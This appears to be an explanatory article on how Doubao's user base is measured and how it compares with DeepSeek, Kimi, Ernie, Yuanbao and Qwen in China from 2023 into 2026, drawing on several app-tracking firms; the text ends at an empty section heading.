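# Doubao's user base and its lead among Chinese consumer AI apps in early 2026

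## Doubao, its rivals and how their users are counted

Doubao (豆包, "bean bun") is an AI chatbot app launched in August 2023 by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok. When ByteDance released Doubao 2.0, a new version of the AI model behind the app, on 14 February 2026, press coverage described Doubao as the most used AI app in China. Reuters' *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'* (2026) reported that it had 155 million weekly active users, or people who open the app at least once in a week. DeepSeek was second with 81.6 million.

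An earlier dispatch, Reuters' *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI chatbot* (2026), attributed the claim to QuestMobile, a Chinese research firm that estimates app use, and specified that the ranking was by weekly users. QuestMobile published the figures in late December 2025, and Caixin Global (2026) dated them to the start of that month, so they don't describe February. The ranking covers only standalone AI apps, which leaves out much of the AI that people in China use.

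### The app, the models and the rivals

Doubao users can chat with the app by text, hold voice and video calls with it, search the web and generate images. The app runs on iPhones and Android phones and in web browsers.

ByteDance also uses the name Doubao for the models that power the app (Fortune, 2026). The full name of the February release was Doubao-Seed-2.0. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service, sells access to these models to other businesses, so a statistic about "Doubao" may have little to do with the app's audience. In April 2026, for example, Volcano Engine put the use of Doubao at 120 trillion tokens a day. A token is the unit of text or other data that a model processes, so the figure indicates computing load, not how many people opened the app.

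Dola is a separate ByteDance chatbot for users outside China, so its users should not be counted in a ranking of apps in China. It launched in August 2023 as Cici and ran on models from OpenAI and Google until February 2026, when ByteDance began moving it to its own Seed models.

Most of Doubao's rivals belong to other large Chinese internet companies. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen app (Qianwen in Chinese), which has the same name as its models. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes Yuanbao, and the search company Baidu makes Ernie. Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, makes the health assistant AQ. AQ was fourth in the December ranking, between Yuanbao and Qwen, according to KrASIA's *Doubao tops China’s AI app rankings* (2025). Two other rivals come from startups: DeepSeek makes a chatbot of the same name, and Moonshot makes Kimi.

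### Daily, weekly and monthly users

An app's daily active users (DAU) are the different users who open it at least once in a day. Weekly active users (WAU) and monthly active users (MAU) are counted the same way over a week and a month. Someone who opens the app forty times in a month and someone who tries it once and deletes it each add one to its MAU.

An app's monthly user count is always at least as high as its count for any week in that month, and its weekly count is at least as high as its count for any day in that week. The gaps depend on how often people come back, so the three measures can rank the same apps differently. In a hypothetical 28-day month, the same 10 million people open app A every day. App B has 28 million users who each open it once a week, and app C has 56 million who each open it once a month, with visits spread evenly over the days.

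| Invented app | How often each user opens it | DAU (millions) | WAU (millions) | MAU (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | Once a week | 4 | 28 | 28 |
| C | Once a month | 2 | 14 | 56 |

Each app is first on one measure, so each could advertise itself as the most used. App C has by far the most users over the four-week month, but people open it 56 million times, compared with 280 million times for app A.

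Real apps also rank differently by audience size and by use. In *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告*, Li Chao (李超), an analyst at the Chinese consultancy iResearch, put DeepSeek on 105.5 million devices in March 2025 and Doubao on 74.1 million (李, 2025). But users opened Doubao 3.29 billion times that month and DeepSeek 2.28 billion times, or about 44 times per device for Doubao and 22 for DeepSeek.

News reports tend to switch between measures without saying so. Reuters cited a weekly count to support calling Doubao "most widely used", and two months later Fortune cited a daily count of 100 million to support "most-used". The two numbers are compatible. Daily counts need particular care because a single day can be exceptional. QuestMobile's daily counts for Doubao in February 2026 range from about 81 million to more than 144 million, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that the higher count followed a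 promotion on state television.

### What Doubao is first among

QuestMobile sorts AI products by how people reach them. In its report on the first half of 2026, published on 14 July, it reported that AI-native apps had 499 million monthly users in May, 85.4% more than a year earlier. TechNode (2026) noted that this count excludes AI plug-ins and the AI that device makers build in. QuestMobile gave separate totals for those and for use on personal computers.

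| QuestMobile category | What belongs in it | MAU (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-native apps | Standalone apps built around AI, such as Doubao, DeepSeek and Yuanbao | 499 |
| In-app AI features ("plug-ins") | AI functions inside apps made for something else, such as Baidu's search app, Douyin or WeChat | 644 |
| Phone makers' assistants | Assistants that come with the phone, such as Huawei's Xiaoyi or Xiaomi's Super Xiaoai | 755 |
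| PC web | AI websites that people open in a computer's browser | 172 |
| PC programs | AI software that people install on a computer | 18 |

Doubao competes for first place in the top row, which is smaller than the two below it. Phone makers have an advantage. In a report on the smartphone market, QuestMobile (2025) observed that people have to download a standalone AI app, open it and know what it does, whereas a phone maker can put AI into the camera and other functions they already use.

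The effect on the ranking is clearest in September 2025, for which figures for individual products are available. Doubao led the AI-native apps that month with 172 million monthly users, but the AI search feature in Baidu's app had 347 million and the AI features in Douyin had 215 million, according to Parameter, a news site that reported QuestMobile's data. In a single list of apps and features, Doubao would have come third, just ahead of WeChat's AI features at 166 million.

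Counting standalone apps and AI features inside other apps in a single list would also change how the companies rank. Baidu had no app in December's top five, but its search feature had twice Doubao's monthly audience in September. Tencent's AI inside WeChat reached five times as many people as Yuanbao, which had about 33 million monthly users. ByteDance had a larger AI audience in Douyin than in Doubao.

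There is still a good case for counting AI-native apps separately from AI features in other apps. Someone who opens Doubao has decided to use an AI product, while someone who searches in Baidu's app may simply be shown an AI answer. A count that treats both as equal users of AI is a poor measure of which chatbot people prefer. "First among AI-native apps" is therefore a meaningful position, and Doubao held it in September 2025. The press usually shortens the phrase to "most used AI app", which was a doubtful claim at that time.

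The totals in the table do not add up to a number of people. Their sum is almost 2.1 billion, and QuestMobile counted 1.28 billion mobile internet users in all of China in March 2026, as China Innovation Watch reported. Many people must appear in several rows. In September 2025 the AI-native apps had 287 million monthly users, the in-app features 706 million, and all AI apps together 729 million, so at least 264 million users of AI-native apps, or more than nine in ten, also used AI inside another app. (The in-app total was higher then than in 2026. Either fewer people used these features or QuestMobile drew the category differently.)

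Many people also use more than one chatbot. The three largest AI-native apps in the half-year report are Doubao with 382 million monthly users, Qwen with 167 million and DeepSeek with 130 million. Their total of 679 million is well above the 499 million users of the whole category, so Qwen can gain users without Doubao losing any.

QuestMobile also publishes growth rates for the AI-generated content (AIGC) sector, but these cover more than chatbots. China Innovation Watch described the sector as including video generation tools and AI features built into smartphones, as well as assistants such as Doubao.

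### Who does the counting

QuestMobile supplies most of the figures that the press cites, but it discloses little about how it obtains them. Its *Company Profile* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the users of its data, so it sells to companies that it ranks, though it has no obvious reason to favour one of the three, since all are clients. Its product page advertises more than 160 indicators, including downloads, installations and uninstallations, and separate data on mini programs, the small applications that run inside WeChat, Alipay or Baidu. Neither page explains how the firm tracks activity on phones, how many phones it tracks or how it estimates national figures from them. The disclaimer in its smartphone report lists its sources as its own databases, public information, data that companies authorise it to use, and surveys, and does not guarantee that the results are accurate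 or complete.

QuestMobile also appears to count phones rather than people as "users". For June 2025 it counted 288 million active Huawei phones and gave Huawei 22.7% of the market, which implies about 1.27 billion active phones. Its count of mobile internet users for the same month was 1.267 billion. The official China Internet Network Information Center, which counts people, reported 1.116 billion. China Innovation Watch's *China internet in 2025* attributed the gap to people with several devices or accounts. If the same applies to Doubao, its 155 million weekly users represent somewhat fewer than 155 million people. The ranking of the apps would stay the same as long as people with two phones do not strongly prefer one chatbot.

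iResearch is more open about its unit. 李 labelled the figures as monthly devices and took them from UserTracker, a database that monitors behaviour on desktop computers and smart devices. The closing notes explain that iResearch combines monitoring data with a statistical model, and they warn that the sample affects the results. They do not give its size.

AICPB, a Chinese tracker of AI products, often reports different numbers from QuestMobile. It estimates chatbots' daily users and also tracks visits to their websites, which an app ranking would miss. Tech Edition (2025) cited AICPB's finding that traffic to DeepSeek's site had fallen by 9.6% a month since March 2025. National Technology News' *ByteDance's Doubao tops Lunar New Year AI race* repeated AICPB's daily counts for the 2026 holiday without explaining how AICPB produces them, so an outsider cannot tell which tracker to trust when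 the two disagree.

*State of Mobile 2026*, the annual report of the American market research firm Sensor Tower, uses data from Apple's App Store and Google Play, according to the summary *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*. Google Play does not operate in mainland China, where Android users get their apps from stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi and others, so in practice the firm's Chinese figures cover only iPhones. Fortune (2024) reported that Doubao had more than 4 million monthly users, the most of any Chinese chatbot, but that figure counted only users on Apple's system. According to QuestMobile, iPhones made up about 21% of active phones in China in June 2025, and their owners may not choose the same apps as everyone else.

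The companies could settle many of these questions, since their own servers record who uses a chatbot, but they publish only the figures that suit them, in units they choose. After the state television gala of February 2026, ByteDance announced that Doubao had handled more than 1.9 billion AI queries during the show, a figure that cannot be converted into a number of users. According to Michigan Public, Alibaba had not disclosed an official count of Qwen's daily users by the end of March. Any comparison of the two apps' daily users in early 2026 therefore relies on outside estimates.

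## 2023 and 2024: launch and rise to first place

ByteDance had no chatbot to show when Baidu began inviting people to test Ernie in March 2023. Its own project, code-named Grace, came to light in June. ByteDance had built it inside Feishu, its workplace software, and only selected employees could use it. Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post* that a company representative described it as "still in its infancy". Jiang reported in *TikTok owner ByteDance ratchets up internal test of AI chatbot 'Grace'* that by August anyone with a ByteDance email account could try Grace, and that some employees were lukewarm about it.

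Grace was renamed Doubao the same month. TechNode's *ByteDance's subsidiary tests its AI robot Doubao* (2023) reported that by 17 August invited users could register with a phone number, an Apple ID or a Douyin account. iPhone owners had to install the app through TestFlight, Apple's service for trial versions of apps. Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Its First Large-scale AI Conversation Product "Dou Bao"* reported that people who downloaded the app needed no invitation code, so the invitation requirement probably did not last long.

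Baidu and ByteDance both opened their chatbots to the general public in late August 2023, after the Chinese government approved the release, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Chinese Technology Companies Release AI Services to the Public* (2023). Ernie's five-month head start was therefore limited to invited testers. Kimi followed in October and Yuanbao in May 2024, according to KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*. Doubao thus launched after ChatGPT and Ernie but before most of its current competitors.

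In November 2023 ByteDance put Doubao and its overseas counterpart Cici under Flow, a new division for AI applications. Yicai's *China's ByteDance Sets Up New Division Focusing on AI Applications* named Zhu Wenjia, who ran the company's language-model team, as Flow's head. Around 50 people worked on the two chatbots in early 2024, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Gathers Multiple Executives to Increase AI R&D*, and the division was so short-staffed that it recruited heavily from other departments.

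ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told all staff on 30 January 2024 that the company had reacted too slowly. He said that GPT, the OpenAI technology behind ChatGPT, had not come up in ByteDance's half-year technology reviews until 2023 (Ye, 2024, *TikTok owner ByteDance's chief warns against mediocrity as AI brings disruption*). As an example of waste, he cited a task that staff had forecast would take 1,000 working days, which a closer review cut to 15 (Fortune, 2024). Liang meant the speech to stir up the staff, and it made ByteDance's position sound worse than it was. Sensor Tower estimated that Doubao had already passed Ernie in downloads during 2023.

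### Overtaking Ernie

The first widely reported evidence that Doubao led in users came in May 2024, from Sensor Tower's iPhone-only data. *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* (Zhang, 2024) cited a count of just over 4 million monthly users and an estimate that Doubao had almost 9 million downloads in the year to April, compared with 8 million for Ernie.

Sensor Tower's figure left out Android and so missed most of Doubao's users. ByteDance announced in the same month that Doubao had 26 million monthly users on phones and computers, more than six times Sensor Tower's figure.

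In April, Doubao probably led only among iPhone owners, while Ernie probably still led among phone owners as a whole. iResearch tracks both Android phones and iPhones, and its *中国移动互联网AIGC赛道流量报告* (2024), a report on the traffic of AI apps, found that Doubao did not pass Ernie until June. Doubao was on 31.5 million devices in August after growing by an average of 21.0% a month since January. Dividing 31.5 million by 1.21 seven times gives about 8.3 million devices for January. Ernie was on 21.7 million devices in August after growing by an average of 12.6% a month, which gives about 9.5 million for January.

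QuestMobile's figures point to an earlier date. According to Peng's *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November*, the firm counted 27.5 million monthly users for Doubao at the end of June and about 10 million for Ernie. A lead that wide is unlikely to have developed within a few weeks. The two firms roughly agree about Doubao but disagree about Ernie. iResearch's August count for Ernie is twice what QuestMobile reported in June and again in November. Doubao had overtaken Ernie by the end of June 2024 on either count, but the exact month depends on which firm is right about Ernie.

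The market was still small in August 2024, when iResearch found AI apps of any kind on 5.3% of mobile devices. ChatGPT was absent from it, since AI apps must register with the government before they can appear in Chinese app stores.

### From 26 million to nearly 60 million

Doubao's monthly audience doubled between June and November. QuestMobile counted 56 million users in November, more than half of the roughly 100 million people who used any AI app that month. At about the same time, Jiang reported AICPB's count of 51 million in *China's hottest AI bot*. iDigital, a data firm linked to iResearch, gave a figure of 46.9 million in *2024年移动端AI应用场景研究报告* (2025), apparently also for November. Some press reports put the November figure at nearly 60 million.

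| Month | Who counted | What they counted | Doubao (millions) | Ernie (millions) | Kimi (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | iResearch, worked back from August | Mobile devices | 8.3 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| April 2024 | Sensor Tower | iPhone users | Just over 4 | – | – |
| May 2024 | ByteDance | Users on phones and computers | 26 | – | – |
| June 2024 | QuestMobile | App users | 27.5 | About 10 | 4.6 |
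| August 2024 | iResearch | Mobile devices | 31.5 | 21.7 | 4.6 |
| About November 2024 | AICPB | Users | 51 | 12.5 | 10 |
| November 2024 | QuestMobile | App users | 56 | About 10 | 22 |
| January 2025 | iResearch, in 李 | Devices | 48.2 | 8.4 | 17.0 |

The rows come from different firms, so the drop from 56 million to 48.2 million at the bottom does not mean that Doubao lost users over the winter. In each autumn count, Doubao had at least two and a half times as many users as the second-ranked app. AICPB ranked Ernie second, just above Kimi, while QuestMobile ranked Kimi second, with more than twice Ernie's audience.

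Most of these users did not open Doubao every day. It had close to 9 million daily users in November, according to Jinshi Data's *160 million users lead the AI frenzy!* (2024), an item on an investor news feed. That is about one in six of the monthly users QuestMobile counted, who therefore used Doubao on roughly five days a month on average. The same item gave a cumulative total of 160 million users by the end of November, so about two-thirds of those who had ever tried Doubao did not use it that month.

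Doubao ranked first on phones. Kimi still had the most visited chatbot website in December 2024, although a 48% rise in visits to Doubao's site that month narrowed the gap, according to Li (2025) in *ByteDance outpaces Alibaba, Baidu*.

### How ByteDance won users

ByteDance's largest advantage was Douyin, which had more than 700 million monthly users. A typical new user would see Doubao promoted there, download it for free and sign in with a Douyin account. Chen Yan, QuestMobile's research director, told Peng that Douyin's users were more likely to try Doubao than to try other AI apps.

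ByteDance may also have kept rivals away from that audience. Fu's *Subsidies Can't Buy Loyalty* cites industry insiders who said that Douyin for a time almost "banned" advertisements for other companies' AI chatbots. The insiders are anonymous and Fu gives no dates, so the claim is uncertain. If it is true, Moonshot could buy little or no advertising to one of the largest audiences in China during that time, however much it was willing to spend.

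Douyin seems to have added links to Doubao only after Doubao had reached first place. ByteDance said in May 2024 that it planned to build Doubao into more than 50 of its apps, including Douyin, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Enters AI Arena With Doubao* (2024). But *Doubao Integrated Into Douyin Ecosystem*, a note from the private-company research firm Sacra, dates the first tests of Doubao in Douyin's direct messages and video sidebars to late 2024 and early 2025. Sacra credits this integration for Doubao's audience in 2025, but it came too late to explain the app's rise in 2024.

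Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, also helped by supplying material for Doubao's answers. Fu observed that Doubao drew on articles from Toutiao's publishing accounts, much as Ernie drew on Baidu's content platform and Yuanbao on WeChat's. Kimi had to rely on official public information and other companies' media.

ByteDance also paid for advertising outside its own apps. Fu reported that it bought the search keyword "Kimi" on Bilibili, a video site popular with students, so that people looking for the rival would find Doubao. In *Chinese AI firms are splurging on ads*, Jiang cited an estimate by the marketing analytics firm AppGrowing that ByteDance spent 200 million yuan (about $28 million) promoting its AI products in the third quarter of 2024, and Moonshot spent 150 million yuan. Together, the two companies accounted for about 70% of the sector's spending.

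These estimates are rough. AppGrowing infers spending from earnings reports, user numbers and typical advertising prices, and offers the results "for reference" only. Its figure for ByteDance covers all the company's AI products, so Doubao's share is unknown. The figure may also leave out the value of the promotion ByteDance gave Doubao on Douyin. That omission would matter in judging a ByteDance insider's claim, made after the app passed 100 million daily users, that Doubao's marketing was cheap.

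Doubao also had to keep the users its advertising brought in. It stood out more for its range of features than for its price, since Kimi was also free and Baidu offered a free version of Ernie. By late 2024 Doubao could search the web, analyse data and generate images and audio, and ByteDance had begun testing a video generator in the app. ByteDance also gave it a homely name, a friendly manner and a voice, so people could talk to it instead of typing.

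There is little evidence that this character won users. Jiang attributed Doubao's popularity to a design philosophy that gives AI a human touch, but the two users quoted in the article praised the app's text editing and ease of use. Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026) described a "product-first" strategy, in which the company releases products before the technology is mature and expects the models to catch up, and cited Doubao as an example. The lukewarm staff reviews of Grace are consistent with that strategy.

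Counterpoint Research's *How ByteDance Cracked the Code for Consumer AI in China* concluded that the best distribution had beaten the best technology, which is only partly convincing because ByteDance's rivals had distribution too. Baidu's search engine had 600 million monthly users. Tencent owned WeChat, but its chatbot, Yuanbao, was on fewer than a million devices in January 2025, eight months after its launch and just before Tencent began to advertise it heavily. Alibaba's chatbot, then called Tongyi, was on 3.4 million devices in August 2024. A large audience on other products helped only a company that was determined to direct it to a chatbot, and in 2024 ByteDance did this far more effectively than its rivals.

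### The price cut of May 2024

In the same week it announced 26 million monthly users, ByteDance began selling access to its Doubao models at a very low price, one yuan for about two million Chinese characters. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also cut their prices. Fu, citing the magazine *Caijing*, reported that the gross margin on running models for customers in China fell from above 60% before May to below zero after the cuts.

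This price war does not explain the Doubao app's growth, although both happened in 2024 under the same name. The price cut was for developers and businesses that build on Doubao models, and the app was free before and after it. People who talk to a customer-service bot built on a Doubao model are using another company's product and never open the Doubao app.

The dates also don't support the idea that the price cut drove Doubao's growth. Doubao's first 26 million monthly users arrived before the cut could have had any effect. Its audience doubled between June and November, but Kimi's grew almost fivefold over the same period, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, was not one of the four companies Fu named in the price war. The cut may have helped indirectly by making the Doubao name better known, but it did not lower what ByteDance itself paid for the computing behind every free answer.

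### Why Ernie and Kimi fell behind

Baidu's Ernie had 430 million registered users by November 2024, but QuestMobile counted only about 10 million active ones. Ernie's monthly downloads peaked at 1.5 million in September 2023, just after its public launch, and fell to about 612,000 in December 2024, compared with 9.9 million for Doubao that month.

Li blamed a lack of meaningful updates, newer rivals with more appealing features, and Baidu's failure to set Ernie apart. These reasons are plausible, though the second nearly restates the result. Baidu's decision to charge for its best model probably hurt as well. In spring 2024, Ernie was the only one of China's top five chatbots with a paid tier, which kept Baidu's strongest model from most people who tried the app, while ByteDance charged them nothing. Baidu earned little in return. Sensor Tower estimated that Ernie had made less than $500,000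 from subscriptions and in-app purchases since March 2023.

iResearch's counts suggest a steep fall late in 2024, from 21.7 million devices in August to 8.4 million in January 2025. QuestMobile's suggest that Ernie simply stood still while the market doubled. Baidu renamed the app Wenxiaoyan in September 2024 and presented it as a search assistant, which can't have helped people tell it apart from Baidu's search app.

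Kimi was the stronger challenger in 2024. It first attracted users with its ability to read very long documents. In March 2024 Moonshot raised the limit from 200,000 Chinese characters to 2 million, and daily users of Kimi's website peaked at 346,000. Within a month Alibaba announced a limit of 10 million characters and the software company 360 announced one of 5 million, and Baidu followed.

Moonshot then relied on advertising, especially on Bilibili, where each registered user cost it at least 30 yuan, according to media reports cited by Fu. Investors had earlier estimated the cost at 12 or 13 yuan. Moonshot's spending rose quickly. It spent 199 million yuan in October 2024 alone, about two-thirds of what all AI apps spent that month, according to Zhang's *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze* (2025). Sacra's *Moonshot AI* put the company's 2024 advertising spending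 at roughly $100 million.

The campaign brought users to Kimi, whose monthly audience grew by about 17 million between June and November. At 30 yuan each, the estimated spending from July to October would have paid for fewer than 12 million registrations, so either many people came without an advertisement or Moonshot paid less elsewhere than on Bilibili. Few of the new users came from Doubao. In August 2024, only 12.1% of the devices that used Kimi also used Doubao.

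Fu argued that Kimi's users were not loyal enough to justify the expense, noting that visitors came to its website only about six times each in July. This is weak evidence by itself because Doubao's users opened the app on about five days in November, and Kimi's visitors may have been no less loyal.

ByteDance could more easily afford to attract users than Moonshot could. Moonshot had to pay market prices to reach them, while ByteDance could recruit them through Douyin at lower cost and on a larger scale than its rivals. Kimi had no paid plan and had only experimented with tips of 5.2 to 399 yuan, so each new user added to Moonshot's computing costs and brought in almost no revenue. ByteDance had the same problem with Doubao, but its profitable advertising business could cover the losses.

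Moonshot halted its campaigns in February 2025, after DeepSeek's sudden success had drawn attention to AI apps in general. People familiar with the decision told Zhang that Kimi was now growing without advertisements. Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek's Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget* described deeper cuts, reporting that Moonshot had paused advertising in several Android channels and ended its partnerships with outside advertising platforms. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, claimed more than 36 million monthly users and said the company was now focused on keeping them. iResearch counted Kimi on 20.7 million devices in both February and March.

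## January to August 2025: DeepSeek overtakes Doubao and falls back

ByteDance's Doubao had a comfortable lead at the end of 2024, but DeepSeek had passed it by February 2025. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI laboratory owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, had almost no consumer business before it released a free phone app on 11 January and a new model, R1, nine days later. Doubao was back in first place by August, although some sources date its recovery to the spring.

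### A free model that showed its working

R1 is a reasoning model. Before it answers, it writes out intermediate steps, in which it can check results, correct mistakes and start again. This takes longer but makes the model better at mathematics, programming and other problems with several stages. Anyone with the DeepSeek app could turn the feature on for free and read the steps as they appeared above the answer. OpenAI's comparable model, o1, was limited to paying customers, showed only a summary of its steps and was not available in China. R1 was therefore the first reasoning model that most Chinese users could try, and the visible steps let even people with no technical knowledge see how it differed from older chatbots.

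DeepSeek did almost no advertising, but it received enormous news coverage. On 27 January, Deutsche Welle's *苹果应用商店下载量超越ChatGPT，DeepSeek究竟何方神圣？* (2025) reported that the app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's download chart. The Nasdaq fell 3% the same day, after a little-known company produced a model to rival OpenAI's on a fraction of the budget, according to Lim's *DeepSeek isn’t China’s only new AI model* (2025). The Lunar New Year holiday began that week, so many Chinese families were together and had time to try the app.

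DeepSeek had little reason to advertise. DW (2025) described it as closer to a research laboratory than a technology giant, staffed mostly by young graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company did not care about price wars and wanted to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

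The first rankings made Doubao's fall look faster than it was in China, because they counted users worldwide. KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January* reported AICPB's estimate that DeepSeek averaged 22.2 million daily users that month, more than Doubao. (TrendForce's *China's DeepSeek Hits 20M Daily Active Users, Reaching 40% of ChatGPT's Base* (2025) gave almost the same number for 31 January alone, so AICPB's figure may not be a monthly average.) But only 21% of DeepSeek's use in January came from China, according to *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a ranking by the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. iResearch found DeepSeek on 18.9 million devices that month and Doubao on 48.2 million.

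### Second place with a growing audience

The order changed in February, as the monthly iResearch counts in 李 show.

| App | Devices, Jan (millions) | Devices, Feb | Devices, Mar | Times opened, Jan (billions) | Times opened, Feb | Times opened, Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 18.9 | 88.3 | 105.5 | 0.30 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| Doubao | 48.2 | 59.1 | 74.1 | 1.84 | 2.21 | 3.29 |
| Yuanbao | 0.9 | 14.1 | 42.9 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
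| Kimi | 17.0 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

Doubao lost first place even though its audience grew by more than half in two months. QuestMobile (2025) reported higher figures but the same ranking, with more than 180 million monthly users for DeepSeek and more than 100 million for Doubao in February.

DeepSeek's success may have helped Doubao. According to iResearch and its affiliate iDigital, Doubao had barely grown over the winter, but it then grew by 23% in February and 25% in March. Publicity about DeepSeek brought people to AI apps generally, and ByteDance was well placed to attract some of them to Doubao through Douyin.

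Many of DeepSeek's users had no habit of using AI apps. 李 classed 44.2% of its February users, or about 39 million devices, as newcomers only trying out AI, because they had used DeepSeek and other AI apps on fewer than two days each. In March, 57.4% of these newcomers used an AI app again, mostly DeepSeek. Only 6.2% of the newcomers, or about 2.4 million devices, used Doubao, so most of the 15 million devices Doubao gained that month must have come from elsewhere.

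Doubao also kept its lead in total use throughout the three months, though the lead was only about 12% in February. People opened it about 37 times per device that month, compared with 22 times for DeepSeek. Among heavy users, who use AI apps on at least ten days a month, iResearch found that Doubao's loyal share rose from 40.9% in February to 53.1% in March, while DeepSeek's fell from 41.0% to 38.0%.

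These figures only partly support 李's main conclusion, that a technical breakthrough can destroy everything competitors have built commercially. The conclusion fits Kimi, whose audience stopped growing in March, but not Doubao. 李 conceded that Doubao had used the upheaval to extend its advantage among heavy users.

DeepSeek's website also had a large audience, with 525 million visits worldwide in February, according to data from the analytics platform aitools.xyz cited in *DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT in monthly website traffic* (Cheng, 2025). The figure is not very trustworthy, because the same platform put ChatGPT's visits at only 500 million but its market share at more than six times DeepSeek's.

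### Tencent adopts the rival's model

DeepSeek released R1 in a form that other companies could run themselves, so its competitors could offer the much-discussed model to their own users. Tencent added it to Yuanbao in February 2025. Jiemian's *Riding the DeepSeek wave* reported that Tencent was also testing an AI search feature with R1 inside WeChat, and that when traffic overloaded the feature, WeChat directed people to download Yuanbao instead.

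Tencent, which had a reputation for being slow in AI, backed this with unusually heavy advertising. It increased its spending on 15 February and again on 18 February, and at the peak ran more than 11,000 different Yuanbao advertisements in a single day. Yuanbao briefly topped China's chart of free app downloads. According to KrASIA, AppGrowing estimated that spending on the app had reached nearly 6 billion yuan (about $840 million) by July. That averages about 1 billion yuan a month over the six months from February, compared with about 67 million yuan a month for all of ByteDance's AI products in the third quarter of 2024, also based on an AppGrowing estimate.

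李 took Yuanbao's growth by March as evidence that DeepSeek's technology attracted users even without the DeepSeek brand. But Tencent began its advertising surge in the same weeks, and the figures don't show how much of the growth came from each.

Yuanbao did not keep all of its users. Its average monthly downloads fell by 54% in the second quarter, and QuestMobile counted about 33 million monthly users in September. The estimated spending works out to roughly 180 yuan per remaining user, six times what Moonshot reportedly paid for each registration on Bilibili. This comparison is as rough as AppGrowing's other estimates, and some of Yuanbao's advertising may have run in Tencent's own apps at less than the market price. Still, Yuanbao did not come close to Doubao, even though Tencent had a popular model, an enormous messaging app and more money for advertising than any startup.

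### ByteDance reorganises and adds features

In February 2025, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, admitted that the company had recognised the shift in technology but responded too slowly. He had said much the same about GPT a year earlier. He argued that with more attention, ByteDance could have achieved results like DeepSeek's sooner. Yicai Global's *Tencent Boosts Paid Ads for AI Assistant App* reported that he wanted the company to pursue the upper limits of "intelligence" that year instead of chasing daily users for a particular product such as Doubao.

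The company hired Wu Yonghui the same month to lead basic research at Seed, the team that develops its models. According to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026), Wu had spent 17 years at Google, where he became a vice president of research at its AI laboratory, DeepMind, and worked on the Gemini model. During 2025 ByteDance merged its older AI Lab into Seed under his leadership. KrASIA reported that the company also offered the team extra stock options and suspended quarterly performance reviews for some long-term projects.

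The reorganisation probably had little to do with Doubao's recovery that summer. Doubao was already gaining users when Wu arrived, and basic research takes time to reach an app. According to Caixin, Wu's first major breakthrough at ByteDance was Seedance 2.0, a video generation model released in February 2026.

ByteDance answered DeepSeek more directly in the spring by adding a reasoning mode to Doubao, so users no longer had to leave the app to get what had made R1 famous. HKU Business School's *港大經管學院發佈中文語境下AI「最強大腦」評測* (2025) reported a test of 36 Chinese and American models on reasoning in Chinese. Doubao 1.5 Pro in thinking mode ranked first overall, just ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-5, and R1 was also in the leading group. Other observers rated ByteDance's text models lower. Gordon (2025), in *China's ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S*, wrote that China's most powerful model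 usually came from DeepSeek, Alibaba or startups such as Moonshot.

Grace Shao, an analyst whom Gordon interviewed, saw images and other visual work as ByteDance's strength, and in May the company used that strength in Doubao by adding real-time video calls. Users can point their phone's camera at an object and talk to Doubao about it. This helped people who found typing slow or could not easily describe what they were looking at, and DeepSeek's text-based app had nothing like it. Chow, in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app*, cited Li Bangzhu, the founder of AICPB, who credited ByteDance with constantly asking which practical problems a feature should solve instead of just adding model capabilities.

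Li's explanation is plausible, but nobody has published figures on how many people used the calls or came to Doubao because of them. The calls cannot account for the growth in February and March, and Doubao's audience kept growing in the months before and after they launched.

### DeepSeek's app loses users

QuestMobile's figures show how the gap closed. The first-quarter and July numbers in the table are calculated from growth rates reported in the press.

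| Period in 2025 | DeepSeek MAU (millions) | Doubao MAU (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 187 | 100 |
| Second quarter | 170 | 130 |
| July | 149 | 147 |
| August | 143 | 157 |

DeepSeek's downloads fell much faster than its use. Its average monthly downloads dropped 72% in the second quarter to 22.6 million, while Doubao's rose 9.5% to 29.8 million, according to Tech Edition's *DeepSeek sees sharp decline in chatbot downloads* (2025). Some decline was inevitable because the January to March downloads had followed a worldwide news event.

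DeepSeek also gave people few new reasons to come back. Press reports had led users to expect its next model, R2, in May, but the company did not release it, reportedly because American export restrictions had cut off its supply of Nvidia's H20 chips. A shortage of computing power may have hurt the app more directly. 李 noted that the app stalled when many people used it at once, and that the share of its heavy users with no firm attachment to it rose from 24.0% in February to 34.1% in March. Yuanbao, which ran the same model on Tencent's computing power, improved on the same measure.

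Chen Yan of QuestMobile gave a broader explanation, that people were turning from general chatbots to apps for particular purposes, such as office work and study. This has some support, as monthly users of ima.copilot, a Tencent app for office work, rose by 190% in the quarter, while Kimi's downloads fell by 58%. QuestMobile's further claim that the phase of "mere 'chatbots'" was over is hard to accept, because Doubao, a general chatbot, gained 30 million users in the same quarter.

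Use of DeepSeek's models did not necessarily fall along with use of its app, because people who switched to Yuanbao or Baidu's search app could still ask R1 questions there. DeepSeek could tolerate this shift because it cared more about research than about its audience, but the shift still counted as a loss in app rankings.

### What the switching figures measure

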